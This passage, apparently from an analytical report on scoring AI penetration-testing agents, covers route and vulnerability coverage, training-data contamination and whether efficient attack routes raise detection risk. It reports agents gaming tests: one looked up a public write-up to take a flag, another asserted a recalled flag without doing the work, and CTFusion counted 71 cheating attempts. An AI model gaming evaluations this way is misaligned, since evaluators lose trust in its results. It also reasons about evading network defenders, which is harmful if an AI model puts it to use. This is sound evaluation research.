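More exploration can also be worthwhile. On GOAD, PentestGPT v2 made 18% more calls to its language model than the older systems did on average, but it took over four of the five machines, while none of the older systems took over more than two. Its cost per machine taken over was lower.

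## Should an agent be scored on one route or on all of them?

Evaluators should score an agent on the task they gave it. An intruder who wants the database needs only one route, and exploring further is wasted effort. A tester working for the network's owner needs to find every route, because any route left open could let someone else in. A run that finds one route and stops can therefore be excellent for the first task and poor for the second.

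On the example network, an agent that takes all three routes to the database crosses seven edges, with a total cost of 20. The lowest-cost route totals 5, so the agent's whole-run ratio is only 5/20 (0.25), even though a tester could hardly have done better.

### How instructions and stopping rules decide the result

For attacks inside a network, *AgentCyberRange* tells agents to "compromise as many hosts as you can" and to use as much of the 500-step budget as possible. It also tells them that basic access to many machines usually scores better than full control of one. An agent that follows these instructions will look wasteful if a grader compares its route with the most efficient route to a single machine.

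The benchmark in *RangeFactory* instead scores an agent on how many objectives it reaches, in order, along one planned chain. An agent that also looked for weaknesses on the surrounding machines would earn no extra points and might run out of time.

If the evaluator ends each run when the agent reaches the database, a run on the example network can complete only one of the three routes. Even if the run continues, an agent that already controls the database has little reason to break into it again from the backup server, so the evaluator has to tell the agent that alternative routes count.

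Low coverage can therefore reflect the task rather than the agent's ability. The simplest solution is to run two tests, using cost ratios to score one that ends when the agent reaches the database and coverage to score one where the agent must find as many routes as possible within a fixed budget.

### Routes, edges and goals

Evaluators can measure coverage in three ways. Route coverage is the share of the reference graph's routes that the agent completed. Edge coverage is the share of edges it crossed, counting only edges that lie on some route to the goal. Goal coverage is the share of goals it reached.

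The table compares the example run, which went through the web server after a detour to the print server, with a pair of runs. One of the pair goes through the web server, and the other through the mail server and the admin workstation.

| Measure | Example run | Pair of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Route coverage | 1/3 (33%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Edge coverage | 3/7 (43%) | 5/7 (71%) |
| Goal coverage | 1/1 (100%) | 1/1 (100%) |

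The example run gets credit for three edges. Two are on the web server route, and the third is the step to the mail server, which is the first step of the route through the admin workstation. The step to the print server isn't on any route, so it doesn't count.

Goal coverage is the least informative here, because any successful run gets full marks. A defender who learned only about the web server could close that route and still have two others open. Blocking every route to the database means removing at least three edges, one from each.

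Edge coverage can mislead because it counts partial progress. An agent that takes over the web server, the mail server, the admin workstation and the backup server but never reaches the database has crossed four of the seven edges. Its score of 57% is higher than the example run's, even though it hasn't completed a route.

Edge coverage and route coverage can also differ when evaluators combine runs. Suppose two runs on the six-layer network share only one machine, in the third layer. An intruder could follow either run to that machine and either run from there, so the edges the agent crossed form four routes, although it completed only two. Evaluators should state whether they are counting the routes the agent completed or all the routes its edges form.

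### When routes overlap

Counting routes rewards an agent for finding small variations on the same attack. Suppose the admin workstation in the example network holds login details for ten accounts, any of which opens the database. The one edge from the workstation to the database becomes ten, and the network has 12 routes, ten of which share two of their three edges.

One agent goes through the mail server and tries all ten accounts. Another finds one route through each of the web server, the mail server and the backup server.

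| Measure | Tries ten accounts | Finds three ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Route coverage | 10/12 (83%) | 3/12 (25%) |
| Edge coverage | 12/16 (75%) | 7/16 (44%) |
| Disjoint routes | 1/3 (33%) | 3/3 (100%) |
| Weighted routes | 1/3 (33%) | 2.1/3 (70%) |

The agent that tried ten accounts scores much higher on routes and edges, but its ten routes all depend on the same two steps, so a defender could close them all by fixing the mail server. The other agent's findings are more useful because they show that fixing the mail server would not be enough.

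Disjoint routes have no edges in common. To score an agent with them, the evaluator finds the largest set of disjoint routes within the edges the agent crossed, then divides its size by the size of the largest such set in the whole graph. When routes are simple chains, a standard maximum-flow program can find both numbers quickly. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of disjoint routes equals the smallest number of edges a defender must remove to block every route.

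Counting only disjoint routes also makes coverage usable on large networks. The six-layer network has a million routes but at most ten disjoint ones, since only ten edges leave the starting machine. An agent that finds three disjoint routes scores 30% instead of 0.0003%.

The weighted score in the table divides each route's credit by the number of routes that share an edge with it, including itself. Each of the ten similar routes is worth 0.1, while the routes through the web server and the backup server are worth 1 each.

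Neither remedy works well if every route starts with the same edge, as when a range has only one way in from outside. The largest disjoint set then contains a single route, so any success scores 100%. The weights also all become equal, so weighting gives the same result as the ordinary count. An evaluator could leave out the edges that every route shares and measure coverage on the rest.

### One asset or all of them

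The results for MHBench, the benchmark of 40 networks that Singer and colleagues built, show how much the choice of objective can matter. Most of its networks have several critical assets, which are databases to steal from or machines to control. Singer and colleagues ran each system five times per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per run, and defined three measures:

- Success means that the system obtained at least one critical asset in at least one run.
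- Reliability is the number of runs in which it obtained at least one.
- Total acquisition is the number of different assets it obtained over all five runs, divided by the number in the network.

The table shows results for Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell, both with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Result | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one run | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
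| At least one asset in every run | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| At least half the assets over five runs | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Every asset over five runs | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Incalmo stole at least one asset in 37 networks, but in 28 of those it left at least one asset untouched in all five runs, and in 16 it obtained fewer than half of the assets. It would score close to perfect on a test of whether it could steal something, but a company relying on it to find every exposed database would have missed many of them.

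Part of the reason is that the model sometimes obtained one asset and then stopped, although it could have asked Incalmo's attack graph service for more paths. Singer and colleagues suspect that models have seen few examples of attacks on large networks that use attack graphs. The instructions may also have contributed. Singer and colleagues' example goal is to try to steal data from a network, and an agent could reasonably consider that complete after one database. Running the same model with an explicit instruction to take every asset would help separate these explanations.

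Total acquisition measures goal coverage, and shared steps can inflate it just as they inflate route coverage. In the Equifax-inspired network, an agent needs only one useful discovery to take every asset, because one file of login details opens all 48 databases. In another MHBench network, it needs 15, because each of 15 web servers holds the login details for a different database. An agent that took every asset would score 100% in either network.

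### Counting vulnerabilities instead of flags

EthiBench, a protocol from the security company Ethiack, measures how many vulnerabilities an agent finds. Conde, Mendes and colleagues presented it in *From Controlled to the Wild* (May 2026) as an alternative to tests that end when an agent captures a flag. They used three deliberately vulnerable web applications, in which security researchers had annotated 108 vulnerabilities: 60 in vuln-bank, 28 in paygoat and 20 in xben-090. They instructed the agents to find and exploit every vulnerability.

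The xben-090 application comes from a capture-the-flag benchmark. According to Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*, scoring by the flag alone would miss 18 of its vulnerabilities.

EthiBench matches an agent's reports to the annotated list in three steps:

1. An LLM judge compares each report with every vulnerability on the list and can mark several possible matches.
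2. A program pairs reports with vulnerabilities so that as many as possible have a partner, using each report and each vulnerability at most once.
3. Reports with no possible match count as false positives. Reports that had a possible match but ended up without a partner count as duplicates.

Suppose an agent files three reports about password flaws. One could describe either of two flaws, and the other two clearly describe the first. The program matches the vague report to the second flaw and one of the clear reports to the first, so the agent gets credit for two vulnerabilities and has one duplicate. If the program matched the vague report to the first flaw, both clear reports would be duplicates and the agent would get credit for only one vulnerability. The program's method favors vague reports, because the agent might not have found the second flaw.

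Conde and colleagues tested the judge on 50 reports that experts had labelled, half real and half false. GPT-5.4 Mini, the model they chose, got about one wrong on average. But each real report matched a different vulnerability, so the test didn't include the repeated reports that make pairing difficult. They also used these 50 reports to choose the model, which may make its accuracy look slightly better than it is.

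Vulnerability coverage resembles edge coverage but can differ a lot from it. A vulnerability may give an attacker no new access, several edges can depend on the same vulnerability, and some edges, such as logging in with a stolen password, may involve no software flaw. Suppose each of the eight edges in the example network uses a different vulnerability. An agent that finds only the two vulnerabilities on the web server route controls the database with 25% vulnerability coverage, while one that finds all five outside the database, including the one on the print server, has 63% coverage and no route to the database.

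A company deciding what to repair needs the list of vulnerabilities to see what is wrong and the routes to see which repairs would protect the database. EthiBench partly accounts for importance by awarding between 3 and 50 points for most vulnerabilities, based on a standard severity rating. That rating applies to each flaw separately, so it can undervalue a minor flaw that completes a serious attack.

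### How coverage grows with repeated runs

Repeating a test usually raises coverage, because agents don't do the same thing every time. If runs are independent and a single run has probability pᵢ of completing route i, the expected route coverage of n routes after k runs is:

Coverage(k) = (1/n) × Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ)

Suppose an agent completes one route per run on the example network. It goes through the mail server and admin workstation in 60% of runs, the web server in 30% and the backup server in 10%.

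| Runs | Expected route coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 96% |

An agent that always took the lowest-cost route would have a perfect cost ratio but stay at 33% however many times it ran. That consistency would be useful to an intruder, but it limits what a tester can learn from repeating the test.

*AgentCyberRange* reports both the average and the combined result of three runs. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found an average of 16.1% of the 110 vulnerabilities in the benchmark's web applications per run, but 28.2% (31) across all three. Fourteen of the 31 were each found in only one run. In the tests inside a network, its average was 31.7% and its combined result was 43.9%.

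Agents with the same average per run can differ in how many different vulnerabilities they find over several runs. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each found an average of nine web vulnerabilities per run, but over three runs GLM-5.1 found 17 different ones and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 20.

Combining runs also combines their mistakes. Conde and colleagues ran two penetration-testing agents, Strix and PentAGI, three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Strix nearly doubled the share of known vulnerabilities it found when they merged its runs, and few of its reports were false. PentAGI accumulated so many false positives that its merged result was worse than its average on a score that favours accurate reports. On xben-090, Ethiack says, 75% of the real vulnerabilities that PentAGI found turned up in all three of its runs, so repeating the test added little except errors. (Ethiack sells a competing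 agent, which it says did better than both, but it has published the targets, the annotated vulnerabilities and the scoring code.)

A combined result is hard to interpret without its budget. The 28.2% for GPT-5.5 came from three runs of up to 150 steps on each application, so it isn't comparable with another agent's result from one run of 150 steps. Some of the gain may come from the extra steps rather than the variety between runs. AISI found that newer models' success on its cybersecurity tasks kept rising as it allowed them more tokens, and that about 8% of the tasks were solved only with an increased budget. Comparing three runs of 150 steps with one run of 450 would show which use of the budget works better.

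Evaluators should therefore publish the number of runs, the limit on each, and whether the agent could remember earlier runs. Conde and colleagues started every run with a clean installation and no memory. An agent with notes from its first run could look for something new in its second, which would be a different test.

More runs don't help with attacks that an agent never attempts. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes one run in each of two configurations, on a test with 13 planted weaknesses. One run found 10, the other found 9, and together they found 11. The two that both missed required several linked steps that neither run included.

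### What is the total?

Coverage is a fraction, so it depends on the number of routes in the reference graph as well as the number the agent found. If the graph is incomplete, the score can be too high or too low.

If the example network's graph lacks the step from the mail server to the admin workstation, it shows two routes instead of three. An agent that finds those two scores 100%, although it missed the easiest way in. An agent that finds the web server route and the omitted route scores 50%, because only one of them is in the graph. Both agents found two of the three real routes, so both should have scored 67%.

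After confirming the overlooked route, the evaluator has to add it to the total as well as to the agent's count. Otherwise, an agent that found all three routes would score 3/2 (150%).

Adding real but unplanted weaknesses to the total can change the ranking. In the test with 13 planted weaknesses, one run found ten (77%) and the other found nine (69%). The second run also reported nine extra problems, two of which were real. Counting those two raises its score to 11/15 (73%). If the first run missed both, its score falls to 10/15 (67%) and the order reverses.

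Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review unmatched reports, add the real vulnerabilities to the list and rescore earlier runs automatically. The review should include reports from every agent, since an agent can't get credit for unmatched reports that nobody checks. Even then, most additions will be vulnerabilities that current agents can find. A vulnerability that neither the annotators nor any agent has noticed stays out of the total, so 100% coverage means only that the agent found every known vulnerability.

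Counting only known solutions in the total would make scores neater but would leave out real alternatives. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* warns that restricting generated graphs to the annotated vulnerabilities could stop agents from exploring other attacks that work. *AgentCyberRange* keeps unlisted vulnerabilities separate from its main score and acknowledges that its checks may undercount valid alternative paths.

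Some ranges, such as AISI's Zero Energy, have no list of routes. An evaluator could count the different routes found there but could not say what share of the total they represent.

The total can be roughly estimated from the overlap between runs. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of animals caught both times. In the test with 13 planted weaknesses, the runs found ten and nine, with eight in common, so the estimate is 10 × 9 / 8, or about 11. The method assumes that everything has a similar chance of being found, so when some routes are much harder to find than others, it tends to underestimate the total and therefore overstate coverage.

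## Does following a published solution show that the agent memorised it?

Following a published solution does not by itself show that the agent memorised it. An agent that always takes the route in a public walkthrough may be recalling it, or may just be doing what most intruders would do on that network. The evidence of memorisation is much stronger if the agent uses information it hasn't yet found, or changes its route when evaluators alter details that shouldn't matter.

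The concern is contamination, the presence of a test's solution in a model's training data. A contaminated agent starts with information about the network that the evaluator meant to hide. If the published solution follows an efficient route, the agent's cost ratio will overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar network, but recalling an inefficient route could lower the ratio.

Knowing how common attacks work doesn't count as contamination, since a human intruder would know that too. But this general knowledge can lead an agent to the same route as a memorised solution would.

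### How much do ten matching runs prove?

Suppose the example network has a public walkthrough that goes through the web server, the route that takes the most effort of the three, and an agent takes that route in all ten of its runs. If an agent that had never seen the walkthrough picked one of the three routes at random for each run, the chance of ten matches would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

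This greatly overstates the evidence, because ten runs of one model aren't ten independent choices. A model with a habit of attacking web servers first will do so every time, whether or not it has seen the walkthrough. The web server may also be the most conspicuous target. The chance of ten matches without any memory of the walkthrough depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes:

| How an agent without the walkthrough would choose | Chance of ten matches |
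|---|---|
| Evenly among the routes, afresh in each run | 1 in 59,049 |
| With fixed preferences, where every mix of the three routes is equally likely | 1 in 66 |
| Always the same route, equally likely to be any of the three | 1 in 3 |
| The web server 90% of the time, because it is conspicuous | 1 in 2.9 |

Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the agent memorised the walkthrough, and assumes an agent that had memorised it would always follow it. Under the last row's assumption, ten matches raise the probability of memorisation from 50% to only 74%. More runs would help measure the agent's preference but wouldn't explain where that preference came from.

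The route's high cost is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. From the starting machine, the agent can't see that the last step from the web server has a cost of 6, so choosing that route may be reasonable. The choice is more suspicious if the agent already holds the admin workstation, knows that the database is one low-cost step away, and still goes back for the web server.

A mismatch doesn't rule out contamination either. A model might have memorised a password from the walkthrough and used it on a different route, or memorised a second walkthrough that the evaluator hasn't read.

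### Why agents and walkthroughs often agree

Walkthrough writers tend to publish a route that worked for them, which is often one of the easier ones. Capable agents will find many of the same routes unaided. Models also learn from large amounts of security writing, so they pick up the standard techniques that walkthrough writers use.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports that agents more often completed practice machines with a standard pattern, in which the intruder gets in through a website and then gains higher privileges, and struggled with machines that required unusual discoveries. The difficult machines had write-ups too, because the researchers took their milestones from written solutions. If agents were mainly reciting write-ups, the unusual routes shouldn't have been so much harder. This is only weak evidence that familiar techniques matter, because a model may have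 seen some write-ups more often than others.

Agents also strongly favour certain kinds of attack. Milner and colleagues describe CyBiasBench, a 2026 study that recorded 630 sessions by five agents against three targets. Each agent concentrated on a few of ten families of attack, whichever of four kinds of prompt it received. Such an agent could match a walkthrough every time just because the walkthrough uses the kind of attack it favours.

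An evaluator should therefore compare the agent with a realistic baseline instead of random choice. If security experts who haven't seen the walkthrough take the web server route 80% of the time, an agent that takes it 90% of the time gives little reason to suspect memorisation.

### Stronger signs of recall

An agent that uses a password before finding it must have guessed it or learned it elsewhere. In their 2025 study of GOAD, Happe and Cito searched the command logs for "non-causal attack flows", such as using a well-known GOAD password to skip the attacks that would normally reveal it, and found none.

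That result covers o1 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) tested newer ones on GOAD with a simple 630-line program. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all three domains in three of five runs. The earlier finding may not hold for these models, but Happe and Cito released logs from GOAD runs, which other researchers can search for the same signs.

User names would have been poor evidence of memorisation in the 2025 study because the agent received a list of likely ones. A similar list in a published walkthrough came from the Internet Movie Database, so a model that recognised GOAD's theme might also have guessed names without reading a solution.

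Evaluators can strengthen this check by changing a published password on their copy of the range and recording any attempt to use the old one. If the old password appears nowhere on the range and is too unusual to guess, an agent that tries it almost certainly learned it elsewhere.

Another sign of memorisation is a correct answer without the work needed to reach it. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to obtain a program and run it to reveal a flag. The download failed repeatedly, and the agent found only empty files on its own machine. It then called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag without running anything.

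Milner and colleagues found few cases like this. Of 1,056 recovered flags, 16.2% lacked evidence of either an attack or a valid derivation. In 151 of these cases the flag was directly exposed, and in only 17 was it recalled or looked up externally. Human reviewers classed nine flags as recalled, less than 1% of the total.

Recall could be much more common than measured, because this method mainly detects models that recall the flag itself. If a model recalls the solution and carries out every step, the log shows a real attack and the run counts as a genuine solve. A memorised route through a live network would look the same in the log, since the agent still has to break into each machine.

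To detect a memorised route, evaluators can look for steps that the agent took without first searching for the information it needed. For example, it might connect to the web server on an unusual port without scanning the server, or go straight to the one file that contains a password. One such choice could be luck, but several in a row would be hard to explain that way. Copying a walkthrough's unnecessary steps is also suspicious. If the walkthrough includes a needless visit to the print server before the web server, skill doesn't explain why an agent would make the same detour.

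Evaluators can also close the published route and see whether the agent keeps trying it. Persistence alone doesn't show recall, because agents often stay too long on failing approaches, as PentestGPT did with a stolen password record. Evaluators should therefore also close an unpublished route, such as the step from the backup server to the database. If the agent quickly gives up on the backup server but keeps returning to the web server after equally clear failures, recall becomes a better explanation.

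An agent with internet access may have looked the solution up instead of remembering it. In one run that Milner and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organisers' public write-up and took the flag from it. When Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an agent a web search tool in *CTFusion*, its success rate on published challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They counted 71 cheating attempts, in which the agent copied a flag 63 times and used a write-up eight times. Evaluators can check the log for look-ups or cut off the internet, but neither affects what a model already remembers.

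### Which ranges have public solutions?

GOAD and the practice machines behind BraceGreen have public walkthroughs. Singer and colleagues foresaw that releasing MHBench could contaminate later tests.

Publishing a test's solutions lets a model memorise them, but doesn't show that it has. BraceGreen should be especially sensitive to memorisation, because the agent has to predict the next step of a solution built from published ones. The baseline agent's low score on commands suggests that the agent hadn't memorised the solutions in detail, although it may have remembered parts of them.

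A program generated most of MHBench's networks, so an evaluator could partly guard against memorisation by generating new ones the same way and keeping them private. A model might still have learned the program's general patterns, but it couldn't have memorised which machine holds the useful password.

### Do altered copies change the result?

A copy of a network with different machine names, addresses and passwords should be no harder to attack than the original. If an agent takes the web server route in nine of ten runs on the original but only three of ten on the copy, it was probably responding to something it recognised. If its choices stay the same, the evaluator can rule out that the agent relied on those details, but it may still have recognised the network's layout.

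Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tried altered copies on small Python programs. They took 16 challenges from two public benchmarks and created 24 versions of each, including the original. All the versions kept the same underlying weakness. They tested 13 model configurations, with five attempts per version:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
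| Names changed | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| Processed with software that obscures code | 28.4% |

Changing the names made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on recognising them. But the altered programs should still produce the same flags as the originals, so a model that had memorised a flag could have submitted it for any version. A contamination test that alters the programs should change the flags too.

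The larger falls don't show that the models had been relying on a memorised solution. Across all versions, 97.9% of failures happened because the models ran out of their 200,000-token budget. The added code gave the models more work, and a model with no memory of the originals would have faced the same problem. To use altered copies as evidence of contamination, evaluators need changes that leave the amount of work roughly the same.

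On the example network, evaluators could move the useful password from the web server to the backup server and swap the costs of the two routes. A third version could keep the original costs but change every name and password. Comparing results on the two altered versions would help to show whether the agent remembered the route or responded to superficial details.

### Do models do worse on newer tests?

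A model can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist when its training data ended. Lee and colleagues therefore tested agents on 180 published challenges, from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and on unreleased challenges in five live competitions in 2025. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent systems, with up to three attempts per challenge. The average success rate was 14.4% on the published challenges and 6.3% on the live ones.

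Contamination could explain some of that gap, but so could differences in difficulty. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions' ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks such events, and found them broadly similar. They acknowledge that these ratings are only a rough guide to difficulty and that they can't separate the two explanations.

Lee and colleagues also told one of the agent systems not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. Its success rate with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, or from 49 to 35 solves out of 360. They think this suggests that contamination contributed a significant share of the original successes. The instruction could also have reduced the models' use of ordinary security knowledge, and a difference of 14 solves could partly be chance. It is also unclear whether a model can avoid using memorised information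 when instructed to.

By contrast, *PentestEval* (2025) compares tasks based on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after models' training cutoffs, and reports that models did not do consistently better on the older ones at any stage of an attack. The two findings are compatible, because knowing about a public vulnerability helps less than knowing the full solution to a particular challenge.

Evaluators can also hold the network fixed and compare models trained before and after its walkthrough came out. Newer models usually differ in other ways, so the comparison needs a private network of similar design as well. The table gives invented results, showing how many of ten runs went through the web server:

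| | Published network | Private network |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained before publication | 4 | 4 |
| Model trained after publication | 9 | 5 |

The newer model chose the web server in five more runs than the older one on the published network, and in one more run on the private network. This leaves an unexplained difference of four runs, with a standard error of about three, so the experiment would need many more runs to be convincing.

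### How long does a private test stay private?

Several benchmark developers have tried to prevent contamination. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes how XBOW, a security company, commissioned original challenges and kept them confidential until it released the benchmark. XBOW also included canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help people detect whether a benchmark has entered training data. The developers of another system, CHECKMATE, did not use challenges from the training site HackTheBox because it has so many public write-ups.

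Keeping the challenges private gives the best protection, but only until they become public. Canary strings can still help after that, though other people's walkthroughs may not include them. Keeping a range private also makes it harder for outsiders to check the reference graph. One compromise is to publish some networks as examples and score agents on others built the same way.

### What explains GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench scores?

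OpenAI's ExploitBench results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard it can be to isolate contamination. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. That would be a single edge in an attack graph, so the results are more relevant to memorised attack steps than to memorised routes.

OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes that decision to "contamination concerns". The scores come from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

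| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| New version, 20 recent flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the perfect score "may be artificially inflated" by exposure to historical vulnerabilities. It describes one case in which Astra failed to build a working attack from its assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to take control. This is direct evidence of recall, but it doesn't show how much memory contributed to the other 40 results.

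The two tests also differ in ways unrelated to memorisation. The new one includes official Chrome releases as targets, while the original uses a version of V8 without the full browser. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The new test has only 20 flaws, so even a few like this would greatly lower the highest possible score.

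The scoring may matter even more. The original ExploitBench gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts runs the attacker's code. The new score is probably an average over attempts or targets, because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which can't be a count of flaws solved. If Astra had an independent 39% chance of succeeding on each attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed 92% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some flaws are harder than others, but the change in scoring could still account for much of the gap.

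OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns and reports 11.5% when Sol ran into fewer limits. Sol's score therefore fell by about 67 percentage points between the tests, compared with 61 for Astra, so the contrast doesn't suggest that Astra had memorised more than Sol. A fairer test of contamination would use the same kind of target, limits and scoring for both sets of flaws, and include human experts to check whether the recent flaws are harder.

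Astra's lead over Sol doesn't depend on the older flaws. SRE-Bench tests how well models can work out what a program does without its source code, using tasks from 19 privately developed programs. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from real software and hardware with no planted flaws or predefined routes, where Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and Sol on 17%. Some of those challenges may have allowed the use of known flaws, so recall could have helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

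## Does an efficient route make an agent more dangerous?

An efficient agent is more dangerous than a wasteful one if defenders are watching the network and can respond in time. If nobody is watching, a wasteful route only takes the intruder more time and money, and AI is rapidly getting cheaper. No published test appears to have measured agents' routes and defenders' responses together, so it is unclear how much efficiency matters on a defended network.

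### Why fewer actions could mean more danger

Suppose each action on a network is detected with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n actions all go undetected is (1 − p)ⁿ. If each unit of cost in the example network is one action, the lowest-cost route takes 5 actions and the example run takes 12.

| Chance of detection per action | 5 actions go unseen | 12 actions go unseen |
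|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.28 |

Against weak defenders, the detours make little difference. When each action has a 10% chance of being detected, the agent that goes straight to the database is about twice as likely to get there unseen. The gap between the two agents' chances of getting there unseen is widest when the detection rate is about 12% per action, then shrinks because better defenders catch both agents almost every time. At 50%, even a 5-action route goes unseen only 3% of the time.

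Efficiency also gives defenders less time to act on an alarm. If each action takes ten minutes, the most efficient route takes 50 minutes and the example run takes two hours. A security team that needs an hour to investigate an alarm and disconnect a machine could stop the agent in the example run but not one taking the most efficient route, even if both set off an alarm with their first action.

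The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of extra actions, because detection isn't independent from one action to the next. Defenders who can't detect a technique will miss it every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defenders can't see the agent's activity at all, and a 50% chance that they have a 20% chance of detecting each action. The average chance of detection is still 10% per action, but 5 actions now have a 66% chance of going unseen, and 12 actions have a 53% chance.

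Some off-route work, such as deleting the command history on the agent's own computer, can't set off an alarm in the target network. An evaluator estimating the risk of detection should count only actions that reach the target's machines or network.

### Why a wasteful agent can be just as dangerous

The shortest route isn't always the least likely to raise an alarm, as the example network showed. In the table above, 12 actions with a 2% alarm risk each have a higher chance of going undetected (0.78) than 5 actions with a 10% risk each (0.59).

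An intruder may also need only one success. Suppose a wasteful agent attacks three separate organisations, takes 12 actions in each, and faces a 10% chance of detection per action. If it reaches its goal whenever it goes undetected, it has a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with the efficient agent's 59% chance against a single organisation. This works only if one organisation's alarm doesn't warn the others, and it doesn't help an intruder who needs to get into a particular company.

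Real attackers seem to be using AI to attempt more attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI is making attackers faster and more persistent, increasing the scale of their attacks and reducing their costs. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software and cheap access to capable models. It also said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to increase attackers' efficiency as well as their speed and scale. Efficiency in this broad sense needn't mean shorter routes.

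When nobody is defending a network, a bigger token budget can make up for an agent's poor choices. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and the model's results were still improving at that limit. AISI acknowledged at the time that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

The choice of model can affect the cost of an attack more than the choice of route. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a range test with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 did, at roughly half the price. For the price of one Opus test, an intruder could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times, though this helps only if the model can complete the attack.

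Prices are also falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster than this average. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

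The example run costs 2.4 times as much as the cheapest route. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimates, an intruder who waited about four months could make the same run for what the cheapest route costs now. That estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, however, and the cost of intrusions could be falling at a different rate. Cheaper tokens also don't make an agent's extra actions harder to detect.

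### What did it cost to break into Zero Energy?

AISI's Zero Energy range shows what a successful attack on a well-protected network can cost when nobody responds. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models can find their own route through a company network whose design has passed a security review.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections. The company's corporate, management and research systems each have a separate Active Directory. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines automatically looks for attacks. The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on its domains. They had to recover a stored form of the administrator's password for the research domain.

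Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

One of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the higher median of $429 would be a small expense for most criminal groups, so on an undefended network, the difference between the models would matter little to them.

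With a security team on the network, the difference could decide whether an attack succeeds. A team that needed 24 hours to find and remove an intruder would be too late to stop the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, but would stop the typical GPT-6 Astra run with more than 18 hours to spare.

These figures don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra took a better route. Both models had to do original research, in which they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools. GPT-6.2 Astra could have followed the same steps as its predecessor and worked out each one faster. AISI has not published a reference graph for the range, so outsiders can't calculate a cost ratio. The agents may also have done some of the research on their own machine, where a security team wouldn't have seen it.

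A misconfigured router made the attack easier by letting an agent disguise its connections as internal traffic and reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. A reference graph drawn from the network's design would have lacked this shortcut, so the agents' route ratios could have been above 1. Attacking the network AISI meant to build might cost more than $168.

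Most of AISI's other caveats also describe conditions that made the attacks easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a Windows feature that helps protect stored login details, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. There was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

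### Do more capable agents avoid detection better?

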